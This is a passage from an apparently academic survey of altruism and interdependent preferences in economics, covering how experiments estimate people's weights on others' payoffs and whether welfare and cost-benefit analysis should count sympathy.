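A matching is a division in which nobody has more than one partner. It is stable if no two people would both rather be paired with each other than stay as they are. Suppose Ana and Ben would gain 4 each by working together, Ana and Dan 3 each, and Ben and Eva 3 each, while other pairs would gain nothing. If all four are selfish, Ana and Ben pair up, for a total of 8. Pairing Ana with Dan and Ben with Eva would give a total of 12, but Ana and Ben would leave for each other because each would gain 4 instead of 3.

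Suppose everyone now puts a weight of $w$ on every other person's payoff. If Ana and Ben leave Dan and Eva, Ana and Ben each gain 1, while Dan and Eva each lose 3. Ana's and Ben's corrected utilities each change by $1 - 5w$, which is negative when $w$ is above 0.2. Above that weight, Ana and Ben care enough about Dan and Eva to stay with them, so the better matching is stable.

It doesn't make the worse one unstable. If Ana and Ben are already together and Ben leaves for Eva, he loses 1, Eva gains 3 and Ana loses 4, so his corrected utility falls by $1 + w$. Above a weight of 0.2, Ana and Ben would both welcome a simultaneous switch that gave Dan and Eva partners, but neither will leave first.

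## Can the weights be recovered from people's choices?

Ana and Ben's better matching becomes stable once everyone's weight passes 0.2, so predicting whether it will last requires knowing the weights. A single yes-or-no choice sets only an upper or lower limit on a weight. If Ana gives up 3 so that her brother gains 10, her weight on him is above 0.3. If she then refuses to give up 3 so that he gains 5, it is below 0.6. More offers narrow the range, as long as her weight stays the same.

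These numbers, like Edgeworth's coefficient, are meaningful only once the units are fixed. Experimenters fix them by using money as the unit or by assuming that everyone has the same private utility function.

### From observed weights to direct ones

Choices between allocations reveal only reduced-form weights, which mix a person's own feelings with those of the people they care about. If an observer knows everyone's reduced-form weights and concern is utility-based, simple algebra separates the two. Let $B$ be the matrix of observed weights, with one row per person and ones on the diagonal. Solving the utility system gave $(I-A)^{-1}$, where $A$ holds the direct weights. $B$ is that matrix with each row divided by the person's weight on their own payoff. Inverting $B$ therefore gives $I-A$ with its columns rescaled, and

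$$a_{ij} = -\frac{(B^{-1})_{ij}}{(B^{-1})_{jj}}$$

Suppose an experimenter finds that Clara puts 2/3 on Ana's payoff and 1/3 on Ana's brother's, that Ana and her brother put 1/2 on each other's, and that neither puts any weight on Clara's. With the rows and columns in the order Clara, Ana, brother,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac23 & \tfrac13\\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac23 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac43 & -\tfrac23\\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & \tfrac43\end{pmatrix}$$

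Clara's direct weight on Ana is $\tfrac23 \div \tfrac43 = 0.5$, and her direct weight on the brother is zero. She seems to care about him only because his good fortune pleases Ana. An experimenter could not have worked this out from Clara's choices alone.

The formula gives an answer even if its premise is false. If Clara simply likes both siblings and cares about their payoffs, the formula still gives her a direct weight of zero on the brother. As before, the experimenter could check the premise only by seeing whether Clara's weights changed when someone else's feelings changed.

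### Generosity or a curved utility function?

A single gift can't determine both the weight $w$ that a person puts on someone else and the curvature $r$ of the utility function. Suppose Ana gives a stranger 20 dollars out of 100. Her weight on the stranger is 0.25 if private utility is the logarithm of money and 0.5 if it is the square root. More generally, let the value of an extra dollar be proportional to $x^{-r}$, where $x$ is a person's payoff. If Ana keeps $s$ and the other person gets $o$, then $w = (o/s)^r$.

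Changing the price of giving can separate them. If each dollar Ana gives up brings the stranger $t$ dollars, her best choice satisfies

$$\frac{o}{s} = (wt)^{1/r}$$

When $t$ rises from 1 to 3, Ana still gives up 20 dollars if her utility is logarithmic, but 43 dollars if it is the square root. We can therefore infer $r$ from how strongly she responds to the price, and then $w$ from the size of her gift.

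This method assumes that her utility has the same curvature in her own money as in the stranger's. Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, simulated cases where the curvatures differ. They created 60 artificial dictators who made 50 decisions each, gave all of them a weight of 1, and then estimated the weights as if the curvatures were the same. The table converts their average estimates so that one's own utility counts as 1.

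| Groups compared | The only real difference | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's utility from their own money is more curved | 2.2 and 0.28 |
| Pure altruists and people who enjoy giving | The second group's utility from giving is more curved | 3.3 and 0.45 |
| People given 20 dollars beforehand and people given nothing | The 20 dollars | 1.6 and 1.0 |

In all three comparisons, a standard statistical test wrongly found a difference in altruism in every simulated trial. The curvatures in the first two rows are far apart, so the simulations show how large the error could be rather than how large it is in published studies. But the effect of wealth also appears in a field experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop, which Gauriot and colleagues cite. Rich households behaved more generously than poor ones, but no longer appeared more generous once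 the analysis accounted for poor households' greater need for the money.

Gauriot and colleagues propose measuring both curvatures in separate tasks and estimating them jointly with the weight. This requires many decisions from each person, so they also suggest a shorter check based on Christine Exley's method. The experimenter finds how much a charity must receive for a person to value it as much as 1 dollar for themselves. If that amount is 2 dollars, then 2 dollars for themselves should be worth as much as 4 for the charity. If 3 is enough, their utility is more curved for their own money than for the charity's, and the usual estimate of their weight is too high.

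### Do people's gifts fit any utility function?

All these estimates assume that a person's gifts maximise some utility function. Economists can test that assumption without specifying the function. Suppose Ana has 60 tokens, each worth 1 dollar to her or 2 dollars to a stranger, and she chooses 55 dollars for herself and 10 for the stranger. In a second round, each token is worth 2 dollars to her or 1 to the stranger, and she chooses 20 for herself and 50 for the stranger. She could have had the 20–50 division in the first round with 15 tokens to spare, and the 55–10 division in the second with 22.5 to spare. If she always prefers more money for either person, her choices imply that each division is better than the other, so no utility function can explain both.

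The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles. If a person's choices satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function explains them all. Economists measure the size of a violation by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove it. Ana's contradiction disappears once her budgets are a quarter smaller, so her score is 0.75 on a scale where 1 means full consistency.

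Andreoni and John Miller applied the test to giving in 2002. Their 176 subjects each made 8 or 11 such choices. Only 18 subjects violated the axiom, whereas about three quarters of people choosing at random would have, and most of the violations were small. Andreoni and Miller then grouped the subjects by which of three standard preferences was closest to their choices. About 47 per cent were closest to pure selfishness, 30 per cent to equalising the two payoffs, and 22 per cent to giving each token to whoever would get more from it. About 43 per cent of subjects matched one of the three exactly.

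Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected far more data per person. Each of the 76 subjects in their main experiment made 50 choices by clicking on a graph, which was enough to estimate a separate utility function for each person. Most subjects' choices were close to fully consistent. About a quarter were perfectly selfish, and very few fitted any other textbook type exactly. An early version of the paper describes a range from utilitarian (maximising the total payoff) to Rawlsian (maximising the lower payoff). In a further experiment, people divided money among themselves and two others, which let Fisman and colleagues separate how much someone gives up for others from how they trade one other person's payoff against another's. Estimating affinity weights requires both measurements, because Ana could be generous to everyone or merely favour her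 brother over Clara.

People can pass the test even if concern for the recipient doesn't explain their gifts. Someone who follows a rule of handing over half the tokens, whatever they are worth, never violates the axiom and would appear to have logarithmic utility and a weight of exactly 1.

### Caring about the result or about giving

A donor may also enjoy the act of giving. Andreoni's model of impure altruism, from 1989 and 1990, adds this warm glow to concern for the result. In a logarithmic version, a donor with income $y$ who gives $g$ to a cause that receives $G$ from others maximises

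$$\ln(y-g) + w\ln(G+g) + h\ln g$$

where $h$ is the strength of the warm glow. Economists test for it by changing what others give. Suppose the government taxes the donor 1 dollar and passes it to the cause. If $h$ is zero, she cuts her gift by exactly 1 dollar, for the same reason that income moving between Becker's parent and child changes nothing. A donor with a warm glow cuts it by less, because a tax doesn't give her the pleasure of giving.

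How much a small tax of this kind reduces a donor's gift depends on how much the cause already receives. Take a donor with an income of 40, a $w$ of 0.5 and an $h$ of 0.1. If others give 4, she gives 13, and the tax reduces her gift by 84 cents per dollar. If others give 28, she gives 6.5, and the tax reduces her gift by 36 cents per dollar. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but when the cause has more, her own gift adds less to the result and warm glow makes up more of her motive.

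This helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002) studied American donations to 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992, and found little sign that government funding reduced private gifts. They concluded that warm glow alone was driving donations at the margin. But one donor adds almost nothing to what a large charity receives, so the same result would appear even if donors cared a good deal about the people it helps. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) therefore measured the reduction for the same cause at a low and a high level of giving by others, and found that it was smaller at the high level, as impure altruism predicts. They also found that warm glow was weak and that altruism explained most of the giving.

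Another design gives the recipient money of their own. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) varied this amount and found that pure altruism could explain the choices of 40 per cent of dictators, and impure altruism those of 66 per cent. Impure altruism includes pure altruism as a special case, so adding warm glow explains the choices of roughly another quarter of the dictators and leaves a third unexplained. Some of the rest may be comparing themselves with others. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen tested several models on one set of charitable gifts in *Testing Motives for Charitable Giving* (2014) and found that concern for how one's consumption or donation compares with other people's explained more than impure altruism did.

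### Repaying kindness

Someone who gives to a person who has just helped them may be repaying a kindness. James Cox (2004) separated this motive from altruism in a trust game, in which one player can send money that triples on the way and the other can return some of it. In a comparison treatment, the second players had the same amounts to divide, but no first player had chosen to send the money. Second players returned more when a first player had chosen to send it. An estimate of altruism from the trust game alone would have included that extra amount in the weight.

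A model can instead let the weight depend on what the other person does. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, asked which patterns of choice would justify this. They start with a person's preferences over their own strategies, including random mixtures of them, while the other player's strategy stays fixed. They assume that these preferences obey the usual rules of expected utility. They also assume that if two strategies leave the other player equally well off, the person prefers the one that pays them more. It follows that the person acts as if maximising

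$$u_i + a(\sigma_j)\,u_j$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the players' private utilities and $\sigma_j$ is what the other player does. The weighted sum is therefore more than a convenient guess, but nothing in these assumptions forces the weight to stay the same when the other player's behaviour changes.

A further condition makes the weight rise whenever the other player's strategy is nicer, meaning that it raises the highest payoff available to the person or, on another measure, the lowest. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, Ana can get 3 or 5 if her brother cooperates and 0 or 1 if he defects, so cooperating is nicer by either measure. If her weight on him is 0.7 when he cooperates and 0.2 when he defects, she will make the same choice he does. No constant weight produces that pattern, because she needs a weight above 2/3 to cooperate when he cooperates and below 1/4 to defect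 when he defects.

An observer generally can't determine these weights when the person has only two strategies (Segal and Sobel 2008, *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*). The payoffs to Ana and her brother from all her mixtures of cooperating and defecting lie on a straight line, so an observer learns only which end she prefers. If she has a third strategy whose payoffs are off that line, the possible payoffs form a triangle. Ana will then be indifferent between some mixtures that are better for her and others that are better for her brother, and the rate at which she trades her own payoff for his is her weight.

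### Altruism, morality and beliefs

A Kantian's choices can resemble an altruist's. An observer can tell the two apart in the hunting game from the discussion of evolution, but only if the observer knows what the hunter expects her partner to do. Suppose Ana hunts a stag. If she expects her partner to hunt a stag too, even a selfish person would make her choice. If she expects her partner to hunt a hare, no weight on the partner's payoff explains her choice, but a degree of morality above 1/3 does.

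Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger used this kind of contrast to estimate social preferences and Kantian morality together. Their subjects played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, and reported what they expected others to do. Two types described the group well, one combining Kantian morality with inequity aversion and the other combining it with spite. An analyst who left morality out would have tried to explain all cooperation by concern for the other person, and so would probably have missed the second type's spite.

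### What other models require of choices

Kirsten Rohde (2010) found conditions on choices that hold exactly when someone has Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. Some consequences of their formula are easy to test. If Ana prefers one division to another, she must still prefer it after everyone's payoff in both divisions rises by 5, or after all the payoffs double. She violates the first condition if she stops caring about a gap of 5 once everyone is rich.

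The same model needs an extra parameter when chance is involved. Suppose a coin flip gives 10 to either Ana or her brother and nothing to the other, and Ana has an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.6. If she judges the final payoffs, the flip is worth 4 when she wins and −10 when she loses, or −3 on average. If she judges the chances, each of them expects 5, so the flip is worth 5. Kota Saito (2013) gave axioms under which a person takes a weighted average of the two values:

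$$V = \delta\,U(\text{expected payoffs}) + (1-\delta)\,(\text{expected } U)$$

If Ana finds the flip exactly as good as 1 each for certain, her $\delta$ is 0.5. An observer who assumed she cared only about final payoffs would underestimate how much she dislikes inequality.

Dziewulski and Woźny compare altruists by their choices, without using numerical weights. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child, whatever it wants, likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's. To decide whether a parent is altruistic at all, they compare the parent's choices with the parent's core preferences, which determine the parent's choices when the child is indifferent. An altruistic parent departs from these preferences only when the child disagrees with them.

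This gives a test that needs no units. Suppose a child prefers the beach, but a parent sends them to a museum. If the parent is altruistic, they must also choose the museum for any child who prefers it. A parent who sends a child who prefers the museum to the beach is thwarting children. The observer must see the same person choose for people who want different things, and the test assumes that this person knows what they want. It can rank two parents only if one is better for every possible child, so it can't rank two parents who simply impose their own different tastes.

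### Does the weight survive a change in the options?

An estimated weight is useful only if it predicts choices in new situations. Adding an option that a person doesn't want should not change their choice. Suppose Ana has 10 dollars and a stranger has 5, private utility is logarithmic, and her weight on the stranger is 2/3. She gives away 1 dollar, which leaves them with 9 and 6. If the rules now let her take money as well, she should still give 1, because taking moves her further from the division she likes best.

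In 2007, John List tested whether giving in dictator games depends on the options available. When dictators could only give, 71 per cent gave something. The figure fell to 35 per cent when they could also take 1 dollar, and to 10 per cent when they could take up to 5. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found less giving when taking was possible. Both suggested that the list of options influences what people choose, perhaps because people infer from it what the experimenter considers acceptable. This casts serious doubt on weights estimated from ordinary dictator games, where giving nothing is the most selfish option and any gift looks like altruism.

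Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-Based Altruism*, argue that the weight may be stable and that private utility has the wrong shape in most models. They take the shape from prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people judge a payoff against a reference point, feel losses more than equal gains, and become less sensitive as gains or losses grow. Suppose a gain of $z$ above the reference point is worth $\sqrt{z}$ and a loss of $z$ is worth $-2\sqrt{z}$. If Ana's reference point is 5, the stranger's is 6, and Ana gives the stranger a weight of 0.2, her best choices are as follows.

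| What Ana may do | Her best choice |
|---|---|
| Give up to 5 dollars | Gives 1.15 |
| Give up to 5 dollars or take 1 | Gives 1.15 |
| Give up to 5 dollars or take up to 5 | Takes all 5 |

The first dollars taken below the reference point hurt the stranger most, and each further dollar hurts her less. Once the agent has taken those first dollars, she may as well take everything. In List's experiment, too, many of those who took money took as much as they could.

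The model also explains why some people give when asked but pay to avoid being asked. A recipient who never hears about the game forms no expectations, so the dictator can leave without disappointing anyone. Freely chosen reference points could explain almost any behavior, so Breitmoser and Vorjohann estimated their model on some experiments and used it to predict others, drawing on about 6,500 decisions by 981 people. It predicted better than a standard altruism model in every combination of experiments. Adding either warm glow or envy and guilt to the standard model did not reliably improve its predictions. A later version, *Fairness-based Altruism* (Breitmoser and Vorjohann, 2022), derives the reference points from people's other income and the default outcome, which leaves less freedom to adjust them.

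Their analysis excludes experiments in which people can avoid information, and choices in those experiments are harder to explain with the weight. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let dictators choose between 6 for themselves with 1 for the recipient, and 5 each. Choosing 5 each requires a weight above 1/4, and 74 per cent of dictators did so. In another treatment, dictators still got 6 from one option and 5 from the other, but the recipient's payoffs from those options were equally likely to be 1 and 5 or 5 and 1, respectively. Dictators could click a button to find out which, for free.

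Someone with a weight of $w$ who doesn't look should take the 6, for an expected corrected utility of $6 + 3w$. Someone who looks, and gives up a dollar only when it helps the recipient, can expect $5.5 + 5w$. Looking is therefore better for anyone whose weight is above 1/4, and these are the same people who would choose 5 each in the original game. Yet 44 per cent of dictators didn't look, and only 38 per cent chose 5 each when the hidden payoffs were those of the original game.

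Many of these dictators apparently wanted to avoid seeming selfish, to others or to themselves, more than they wanted the recipient to have money. Giving in the original game therefore overstates their weights. The samples were small, with 19 dictators in the original game and 32 in the hidden one, but an experimenter who wants to measure concern for others should at least let people choose not to learn how their decisions affect the recipient, and record who does so.

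### Preferring similar people or meeting them

For affinity weights, the observer also has to decide how to interpret choices that favour similar people. When people divide 100 dollars between a member of their own group and an outsider, economists usually take a larger share for the insider as evidence of a stronger preference. *Interpersonal Uncertainty* (2024) tests that interpretation by pairing this choice with a non-social decision. Uncertainty alone could produce an unequal split. Suppose Ana has logarithmic utility and weights both people equally. She is sure the insider will use the gift card she sends, but thinks there is only an even chance that the outsider will. She will give the insider 67 dollars and the outsider 33, so her weight on the outsider will look half as large as it is.

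Friendships raise a similar problem. If a fifth of a school's students belong to a group but make up half of one another's friends, they may prefer their own group, or they may just share classes and neighbourhoods. Sergio Currarini, Matthew Jackson and Paolo Pin found a way to separate these explanations by looking at how many friends people have as well as who they are. In their model, people look for friends until another one is no longer worth the effort. If people prefer their own group, members of a large group meet more people they like, so they keep looking for longer and make more friends. A bias in whom they meet instead makes their own group a larger share of their friends than of the school.

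In 2010, they applied this to friendships between students at American high schools. The table shows how much students valued a friend of another race relative to a friend of their own race.

| Students | Value of a friend of another race |
|---|---|
| Asian | 90% |
| White | 75% |
| Hispanic | 65% |
| Black | 55% |

Meetings were also biased, more so in large schools. The bias in meetings was more than seven times as strong for Asian students as for White students, although Asian students had the weakest preference for their own race of the four groups. Inferring preferences from friendships alone would therefore have given badly wrong results. However, these percentages measure the value of having a friend, not how much students care about a friend's payoff, and they depend on the model's account of why people stop looking for friends.

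### How people infer one another's weights

People face the same inference problem in everyday life, with much less data. Suppose an observer thinks Ana's weight on someone is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05, her original weights on her brother, a colleague and a stranger. If Ana gives up 3 so that this person gains 10, her corrected utility changes by 2, −1 or −2.5. To allow for mistakes, suppose she gives with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$ when giving would change her corrected utility by $v$. The probability that she gives is then 88, 27 or 8 per cent. By Bayes' rule, seeing her give raises the observer's probability that her weight is 0.5 from 33 to 72 per cent, and seeing a second gift of the same kind raises it to 91 per cent.

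Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They told 80 participants about a woman who picked one of two kinds of candy for herself and another person. The four relevant facts were which kind she liked, which kind she thought the other person liked, which she picked, and whether the two were friends, strangers or enemies. Participants learned three of these and judged the fourth. In Jern and Kemp's model, friends put a positive weight on each other, enemies put a negative one, and strangers put a smaller weight on each other than on themselves. This model matched participants' judgements well, and significantly better than one that ignored relationships. Participants therefore seem to treat a relationship as a weight, though with only two kinds of candy they did not need to judge its size.

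In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how such beliefs change over many choices. First, 83 students watched four computer players with fixed preferences and predicted what the players would do next. The table gives the total error of several models of the students' predictions, where lower is better.

| Model of how students learn | Total error |
|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
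| Remembers only the last choice | 12,058 |
| Starts with a belief and never changes it | 10,684 |
| Sorts players into a few types (best of over 15,000 versions) | About 8,470 |
| Updates a belief over a fine grid of weights | 5,811 |

The students apparently adjusted their estimates of the weights gradually rather than classifying each player as selfish or generous. But they had clear, repeated evidence from players who always behaved consistently. With less evidence, people may well classify others by type instead.

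In a second experiment, 73 students made choices for one another and predicted one another's choices, with payoffs between 1 and 5 points. Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility functions and found that the best one had separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt. On average, students valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other person's. About 27 per cent had negative altruism, and about 16 per cent seemed to prefer less for themselves. The 16 per cent figure is a reason to be cautious about the other estimates, because some of the apparent spite and self-denial may be carelessness. The students received course credit rather than money and had eight seconds for each response.

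## Should a policy count sympathy as part of welfare?

Even a government that knew everyone's weights would have to decide whether to use them. Suppose A and B each put a weight of 0.5 on C's payoff, and C is selfish. If the government adds up corrected utilities, each unit that C receives counts as 2, with 1 for C and 0.5 each for A and B. Taking 1.5 from A to give C 1 then changes the total by −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. The government therefore approves the policy, even though it leaves the three with less money in total and A opposes it despite caring about C.

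With payoff-based weights, the sum of corrected utilities is

$$\sum_i U_i = \sum_j \Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\Big)\, x_j$$

The bracket is 1 plus the total concern that others have for person $j$. If everyone attracted the same amount of concern, the bracket would be the same for everyone, and counting sympathy wouldn't change any decision. But some people have many more friends than others. If D has no friends, the government would rather give 1.1 to C than 2 to D.

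### The case for leaving sympathy out

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, at first wanted to exclude only hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, from welfare. He later excluded all preferences about what other people get, because counting them would give more weight to people with many well-wishers.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people receive external preferences. He gave the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own. Dworkin had the same objection to counting contempt, which would make a despised group's interests count for less.

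Most economists exclude feelings about other people, such as sympathy, from welfare. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that counting them would make the allocation of resources depend on how benevolent and malevolent feelings happen to be distributed.

### The case for counting it

Manski also quotes Fehr and Charness, who take the opposite view. They argue that economics rests on respect for people's preferences, so if people care about equality, it makes little sense to design policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption.

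People may have few other ways to act on this concern. Manski shows that when each person is a negligible part of a large population, and their own interests and social preferences are separable, they choose as a selfish person would. They might still choose a more equal policy if they were in charge of it, like the rich citizen who votes for foreign aid but won't donate alone.

A government that ignores sympathy can also miss changes that everyone wants. If A's and B's weights on C rise to 0.6 and A alone gives C 1, A's corrected utility falls by 0.4, so A won't give, and neither will B. If a tax makes both give 1, C gets 2, and A and B each gain −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. All three are better off, although the total payoff hasn't changed. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, likens C's income to a public good for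 A and B. He proves that a "distributional Lindahl equilibrium" exists and leads to an efficient redistribution. In this equilibrium, each person's share of the cost is set so that everyone wants the same outcome.

Sympathy can also be a pleasure. If C's good luck makes B happier, that happiness is as real as the enjoyment of a good meal. But if B only approves of C's gain and feels no better for it, counting B's approval looks more like counting C's gain twice.

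### Filtering preferences

Robert Goodin proposed a middle course in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Society would start from what people want but filter out preferences, such as malice, that shouldn't influence a collective decision. He argued that this can be a way of respecting people, who often have preferences they would rather not act on. But a filter against malice doesn't solve the opening problem, because A and B are fond of C. To solve it, the filter would also have to remove favouritism, which would remove most affinity weights.

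Mori keeps sympathy but limits its role. Under his principle of individual sovereignty, society follows a person's own preferences whenever a choice affects only that person's prospects. So A's wish that C would wear a seatbelt can't override C's own choice if nobody else is at risk. Mori proves that, given this principle, if people don't care how their outcomes are correlated with other people's, society must maximise a weighted sum of private utilities, and concern for others can influence only the weights.

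This prevents paternalism but not favouritism, because the total in the opening example is already a weighted sum of private utilities in which C has a weight of 2. Mori's method of setting the weights can make the imbalance larger. It takes the geometric mean of everyone's rates of exchange between two people. Suppose A and B put a weight of 0.5 on C and every other weight is 0.1. A gain for C then counts 0.5 times as much as the same gain for A by A's weights, 5 times as much by B's and 10 times as much by C's. The geometric mean is about 2.9, whereas adding corrected utilities would make C count for only 1.7 times as much as A. Mori acknowledges that people with large families or many friends could count for more, and that the social weights would reflect people's prejudices.

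The method can also reject a policy that everyone wants. In one of Mori's examples, the first of three people values everyone's private utility equally. The other two value the first person's private utility as much as their own, but put a weight of only 1/8 on each other's. Mori's method gives the first person a weight of 1 and the others 1/2 each. Suppose a policy lowers the first person's private utility by 17 and raises each of the others' by 16. Their corrected utilities rise by 15, 1 and 1, so all three support it. Society's total changes by −17 + 8 + 8 = −1, so the method rejects the policy.

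Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, start instead from the principle that society should accept any preference that everyone shares. They show that society's ranking must then closely reflect people's ethical views, and must be paternalistic if people are. In a large population, even weak sympathy can outweigh self-interest. If each of a million people puts a weight of 0.001 on each other person, other people's concern contributes about 1,000 to each person's weight, and the person's own interest contributes 1. A government therefore can't always defer to people about their own lives and also accept everything they unanimously want.

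### Costs and benefits to other people

A project passes a cost-benefit test if some way of dividing its costs would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. This is called a potential Pareto improvement. The project passes even if the government doesn't divide the costs that way. This test is narrower than determining which policy produces the highest total welfare.

Bergstrom (2004; published 2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger flat with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay 100 dollars a month for their own room and 50 for the other to have theirs. They gain from moving only if the extra rent is below 200, the sum of their private values. Adding the values they place on each other's rooms raises the total to 300, which would wrongly justify moving at an extra rent of 250. If they split that rent,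 each pays 125 for a room worth 100 and loses 25. Each also dislikes the other's loss, so each one's utility falls by 37.5 in all. The total of 300 is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but omits her regret that he has to pay for it.

Bergstrom's general argument assumes that people care about one another's overall private utility and that nobody wishes anyone else harm. If the private values add up to more than the cost, the government can charge everyone less than the project is worth to them. Everyone's private utility then rises, and so does everyone's corrected utility. Any project that passes the private test is therefore a potential Pareto improvement.

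The converse can fail. Suppose Ana has 100 and her selfish brother has 20, private utility is logarithmic, and she puts a weight of 0.5 on his. A useless project that costs 1 fails the private test. But if Ana pays for it and also gives her brother 20, they end up with 79 and 40, and both prefer this result to where they started, though only because of the gift. To exclude such cases, Bergstrom starts from a situation in which no redistribution of money alone could make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

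Even then, some large projects can fail the private test and still be potential improvements. Bergstrom proves a weaker result about whether to provide more or less of a public good, such as parkland. It assumes that each extra unit costs at least as much as the last, and that people find an average of two outcomes at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose the private values of a little more parkland add up to less than its cost. Society could then have slightly less parkland and use the savings to make everyone better off. If some increase in parkland could also benefit everyone, an average of the two plans would leave the amount of parkland unchanged and still make everyone better off. The starting assumption rules this out, because it would be a pure redistribution that benefits everyone. So no increase can be a potential improvement.

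Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that analysts should add up only private values. Michael Hanemann replied that a value is no less legitimate because its motive is altruistic. Bergstrom's result supports Milgrom's method and is consistent with Hanemann's principle. Counting only private values works in Bergstrom's setting because altruists care about what other people pay as well as what those people receive.

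### Caring about safety but not money

The private test can reject good projects if people care about only one part of others' lives. Suppose a safety barrier would protect Ana's selfish brother, who values it at 100, and Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on this benefit. If she puts the same weight on his money and he pays 100, he gains nothing overall, so she won't contribute. If she doesn't care about his money, his safety is worth 50 to her whatever he pays.

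| What Ana cares about | Weight on his safety | Weight on his money | Highest cost at which neither loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| His overall welfare | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Mainly his safety | 0.5 | 0.2 | 130 |
| Only his safety | 0.5 | 0 | 150 |

If the barrier costs 140 and Ana cares only about his safety, he can pay 95 and she can pay 45, and each gains 5. The private test would have rejected the barrier. Bergstrom reports that Michael Jones-Lee found the same pattern when people's concern for others focuses on safety, and that the right measure of benefits then lies between the private values and the full total including altruistic ones.

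Sympathy can be paternalistic. Ana, for example, might want her brother to wear a helmet he dislikes. If his safety is worth 50 to her and he would wear the helmet for 20, she could pay him 30 and both would gain. Adding up their values would justify forcing him to wear it without compensation. A test that requires everyone to accept the change can count her concern, but only if someone pays him.

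### What surveys should ask

Counting sympathy can greatly change a project's estimated benefits. Bergstrom describes a survey by Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Anne Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay, on average, about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If the extra amount reflects concern for others' overall welfare, adding it to the benefits would greatly exaggerate the case for a project, but if it reflects concern for their health alone, leaving it out would understate the case.

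Survey wording can create the same error. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) gives an example in which two people have 20,000 each and a project would improve an environmental good by 1 per cent. The project is worth 198 to the first person privately and 394 to the second, who is selfish. The first person also cares about the second's overall welfare. In a yes-or-no survey, they say whether they would accept the project if everyone paid the same amount. The first person says yes up to 264, because the second gains a lot at that price. That figure overstates the first person's private value by a third. If the second person cared more about money, the first might refuse to pay more than 159.

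If the first person knows that the second will pay 394, and so gain nothing overall, the first person's answer is 198. An analyst could therefore ask people how much they would pay if everyone else paid what the project was worth to them. But Johansson and Kriström point out that people may exaggerate or understate their amount to influence the decision. They suggest asking one group about the project's value for their own use and another about its total value, with questions about motives to identify altruists.

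Bergstrom proposes asking Alice and Bob what their own room is worth to each of them, ignoring the other's. Such values are harder to separate for the survival of an endangered species, because people may value it for its own sake, for other people's enjoyment, or because they want to do their share. When researchers asked people why they would pay to restore wildlife populations, about 40 per cent said they wanted to do their fair share.

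### Which outcomes are Pareto optimal?

When no weight is negative, every outcome that is Pareto optimal under corrected utilities is also Pareto optimal under private utilities. This is because any change that raises one person's private utility without lowering anyone else's also raises that person's corrected utility and lowers nobody's.

A division can be Pareto optimal under private utilities but not under corrected utilities, which include sympathy. Suppose Ana and her brother divide 120, and each has logarithmic private utility and puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's. Under private utilities, every division that uses all the money is Pareto optimal, even one that gives Ana 119. Under corrected utilities, only divisions that use all the money and give her between 40 and 80 are. Sympathy rules out the extreme divisions, as in Edgeworth's bargaining, but doesn't make any wasteful outcome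 optimal.

Envy can make waste Pareto optimal. Suppose two siblings each give the other's payoff a weight of −0.5, and a windfall of 10 can go only to Ana. Giving it to her would lower her brother's corrected utility by 5, so leaving it unclaimed is Pareto optimal. If they could share it equally, each sibling's corrected utility would rise by 2.5. With weights of −2, no division of the windfall makes both better off, and destroying 1 unit of each sibling's money raises both their corrected utilities by 1.

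Social monotonicity holds when any extra resources can be divided so that everyone gains. According to *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Winter (1969) and Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011) showed that if this condition and some others hold, competitive markets can support any Pareto-optimal allocation once the government has redistributed money. Markets alone may still be inefficient. For example, A and B might both welcome a tax to help C, even though neither will give alone.

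Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, compares Pareto improvement with John Stuart Mill's view that a group may do what its members want if it doesn't damage outsiders' interests. Mill's rule looks more permissive, because an outsider can't block a change merely by disliking it. Green proves that, under some technical conditions, the two criteria coincide if people's preferences are weighted sums of everyone's interests and respect other people's preferences, and if everyone agrees on how different changes in a person's interests compare in size. In the simplest case, a single outsider who respects the others' preferences has no reason to object to a change that they all like and that doesn't harm the outsider's interests.

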